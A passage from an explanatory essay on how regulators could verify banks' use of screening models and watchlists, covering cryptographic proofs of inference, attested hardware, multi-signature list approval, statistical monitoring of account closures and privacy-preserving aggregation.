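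If reviewing an alert takes 500 tokens, reviewing 10,000 alerts takes 5 million. Proving those reviews would keep one chip busy for about 23 days at 0.39 seconds per token, or about 26 hours at Attestable's speed. A large bank could afford that. Proving the score of every payment would take much more computing. At 2.2 seconds each, the billion transactions a month at HKMA's global bank would occupy about 850 machines around the clock. Many banks use models smaller than VGG-16, which would require fewer machines.

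The same tools can prove that a bank trained a model on a sealed set of examples, which would help guard against changes to the labels. For language models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues report that proving each training step takes two to four minutes, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Proving a run of 1,000 steps would take between one and a half and three days, which is practical because banks rarely retrain such models. But the proof covers only the arithmetic, so it would still be valid if staff had labelled the files of an unpopular trade "financial crime".

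*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster check than a full proof, which took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The lighter method sealed a record of the model's internal activity in 5.8 milliseconds and let the client verify part of it in about 12 milliseconds. It relies on an assumption about how distinguishable different computations are, whereas a full proof relies on cryptography. The lighter method seems a reasonable choice for routine checks on a bank, with full proofs reserved for disputed cases.

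### Attested hardware and the copy on a laptop

Attested hardware can run a program in a protected area of the processor that the computer's owner can't alter. The chip hashes the program and its settings as they load, then signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor compares the signed hash with the one in the public log, and if they match, she knows what that chip ran. Xia and colleagues note that this method is fast but requires users to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected area.

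Attestation can also prevent misuse as well as record it. Whoever holds the data can encrypt it and release the key only to a chip that reports it is running the approved code. This would suit the SWIFT searches, where one body supplies the messages and another searches them. It does little for the pipeline list, because a bank holds its own customers' records and can read them without anyone else's key.

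None of these methods detects a copy used outside the official system. The manager could export the customers' names to a laptop, compare them with the pipeline list using free software, and close the accounts by hand, while the official system continued to produce valid proofs.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a partial solution for large computer centres. A device computes short codes, called hashes, from all the traffic entering and leaving a group of computers, so that inspectors can later recompute parts of the work and compare. Hashing short stretches of traffic means storing many hashes but recomputing little, whereas a single hash for a month would require recomputing the whole month. This could expose undeclared work on the connected machines, but not name matching on a separate laptop. Inspectors can find the building full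 of chips needed to train a large model, but almost any computer can match names.

Recording the reasons for closures would probably do more to address the laptop than any inspection of machines. A regulator could require every closure file to name the alert that started it and the sealed settings that produced that alert. A closure that began on the laptop would have no valid reference, so the manager would have to record it as a staff decision and give a reason. Examiners could read those files first.

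### Who may add a name

The log would record the campaigner's name on 12 April but would not stop the manager from adding it. A rule that several parties must approve each entry could prevent the addition.

Apple (2021) designed such a rule for a system that would have compared photos uploaded to iCloud with known images of child sexual abuse. Apple would include an image's code in the list only if at least two child-safety organisations, in countries with different governments, had submitted it independently. Apple would also publish a hash of the list and the match threshold, initially 30 images. An outside auditor could confirm that the list contained exactly the entries the organisations had in common. Apple dropped the plan after widespread criticism.

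Banks could copy part of this. If a European bank screened only for entries that two governments had listed, the Slovenian customer, whom only the United States had listed, would probably not have triggered an alert. An American bank couldn't do this because it has to screen for everyone on the US list. The rule also suits images of child abuse better than terrorism, because most countries ban the same images but disagree about who is a terrorist. Two allied governments may also agree on an unjust listing.

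For a bank's internal list, the approvers could be a compliance officer, an external auditor and somebody whom the regulator nominates. Each would sign an entry digitally, and the matcher would refuse to load any entry with fewer than two signatures. Suppose each approver wrongly accepts one bad entry in ten, and they make their mistakes independently. Then the chance that at least two accept the same bad entry is

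3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

If all three signatories share the manager's opinion of the campaigners, or sign whatever they are sent, the extra signatures add no protection. The bank must also seal the matching software, or a programmer could remove the signature rule.

Bartusek, Garg and colleagues, in *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*, build the approved list of illegal content into the encryption key of a messaging system. They worried that a service provider might use a system beyond its prescribed function, or be forced to. With their design, the provider can identify the sender of an item on the list, but everyone else stays anonymous even to the provider. Any user can check that the key contains an approved list without seeing the list. If several bodies must approve the list, an attacker would have to corrupt the provider and all of those bodies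 while they were creating the key.

They also found a gap in the security proof for Apple's matching method, which could let a dishonest server put many more entries into its list than an honest one would. This is a good reason to have outsiders examine such designs before anybody relies on them. Their own system takes tens of milliseconds to sign or check a message, which is probably fast enough for banks. The main obstacle is that a bank has to read its customers' names to run their accounts, so encryption can't limit it to the names on a list. The system would suit data that pass between organisations, such as payment messages that a government wants to search.

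*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) adds two protections to outside approval of the list. The operator can prove that a particular lawful item is not on the list, and it eventually notifies people whose content it falsely matched.

The pipeline campaigners would welcome the proof of absence, which could show that none of them is on the bank's internal list. But a launderer could ask for the same proof, and if the bank couldn't give it, he would learn that he was on the list. The bank could safely give such proofs only to a regulator. Late notices, like explanations for closed accounts, could also tip off customers, because one who received no notice could guess that the bank had reported her.

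### Watching who loses accounts

Counting the customers who lose their accounts can reveal the effect of a new target, even if the manager worked on a laptop. Suppose charities usually make up 5% of a bank's closures and the bank closes 2,000 accounts a quarter. It would expect to close about 100 charity accounts. If each closure is a separate decision, chance makes that number vary with a standard deviation of

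√(2,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 9.7.

Now suppose the share rises to 9%, which is 180 charities. The difference from the expected number is

(180 − 100) / 9.7 ≈ 8.2 standard deviations.

Chance alone would practically never produce that result. But closures are often not separate decisions. If the bank closes charity accounts in groups of five because the charities share trustees or a payment agent, the standard deviation is about √5 times as large and the result falls to 3.7 standard deviations, which is still worth an inquiry.

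Charities' share of closures can also rise without any change in how the bank treats them. If the bank finishes closing a large batch of money mule accounts and its total closures fall from 2,000 to 1,111, the usual 100 charity closures rise from 5% to 9% of the total. An examiner should therefore also compare the number of charities whose accounts were closed with the number that hold accounts. Even a real increase may have a good explanation, such as a gang that has started registering fake charities. The examiner can check the public log for a change to the internal list, the threshold or the model shortly before the increase.

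Each quarter has to be compared with a fixed period in the past. If the charities' share grew by half a percentage point each quarter, every quarter would be only about one standard deviation above the one before, so comparing consecutive quarters would not trigger an alarm. After eight quarters the share would have gone from 5% to 9%. Function creep would produce this sort of gradual increase, as would a model that learns from its own bank's closures.

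A regulator that watches many groups will get false alarms. With 40 groups and 12 monthly checks, it makes 480 comparisons a year. An alarm set at two standard deviations would go off by chance about 11 times a year, and one set at four would do so about once in 65 years. But the stricter alarm misses small campaigns. With a standard deviation of 9.7, a manager who closed the accounts of 20 extra charities in a quarter would raise the count by only about two standard deviations.

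Pooling figures helps when several banks share a supplier. Suppose ten banks each close 200 accounts, 18 of them held by charities when 10 would be expected. At any one bank, that is a difference of 2.6 standard deviations, too small to trigger the stricter alarm. Together, the banks have closed 180 charity accounts against an expected 100, which is again a difference of 8.2 standard deviations.

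Banks that don't want to show each other their figures can still add them up. If ten banks did this, one that had closed 18 charities' accounts could split that number into 412, −230 and −164 and give one part to each of three collectors. Each collector would add up the parts it received from all ten banks, and the three totals would add up to the overall figure, say 180. No collector would learn any single bank's figure unless all three pooled their parts. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes joint calculations of this kind for American surveillance orders. Judges, police and companies would publish cryptographic commitments to each order and compute overall statistics together.

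All this depends on the bank knowing which customers are charities, and many of the UK firms that the FCA questioned did not record their customers' sectors. The 500 pipeline campaigners would be harder to identify, since most hold personal accounts and no bank should record whether its customers oppose pipelines. An auditor could start from a public petition. If the bank closes 1% of its accounts in a year, about five of 500 signatories who bank there should lose theirs, and 60 closures would be overwhelming evidence that the signatories were treated differently. But to count the closures, the auditor would have to match the petition with the bank's customers, which would create the kind of list that the check is meant to detect. A joint calculation that gave her only the total could avoid this.
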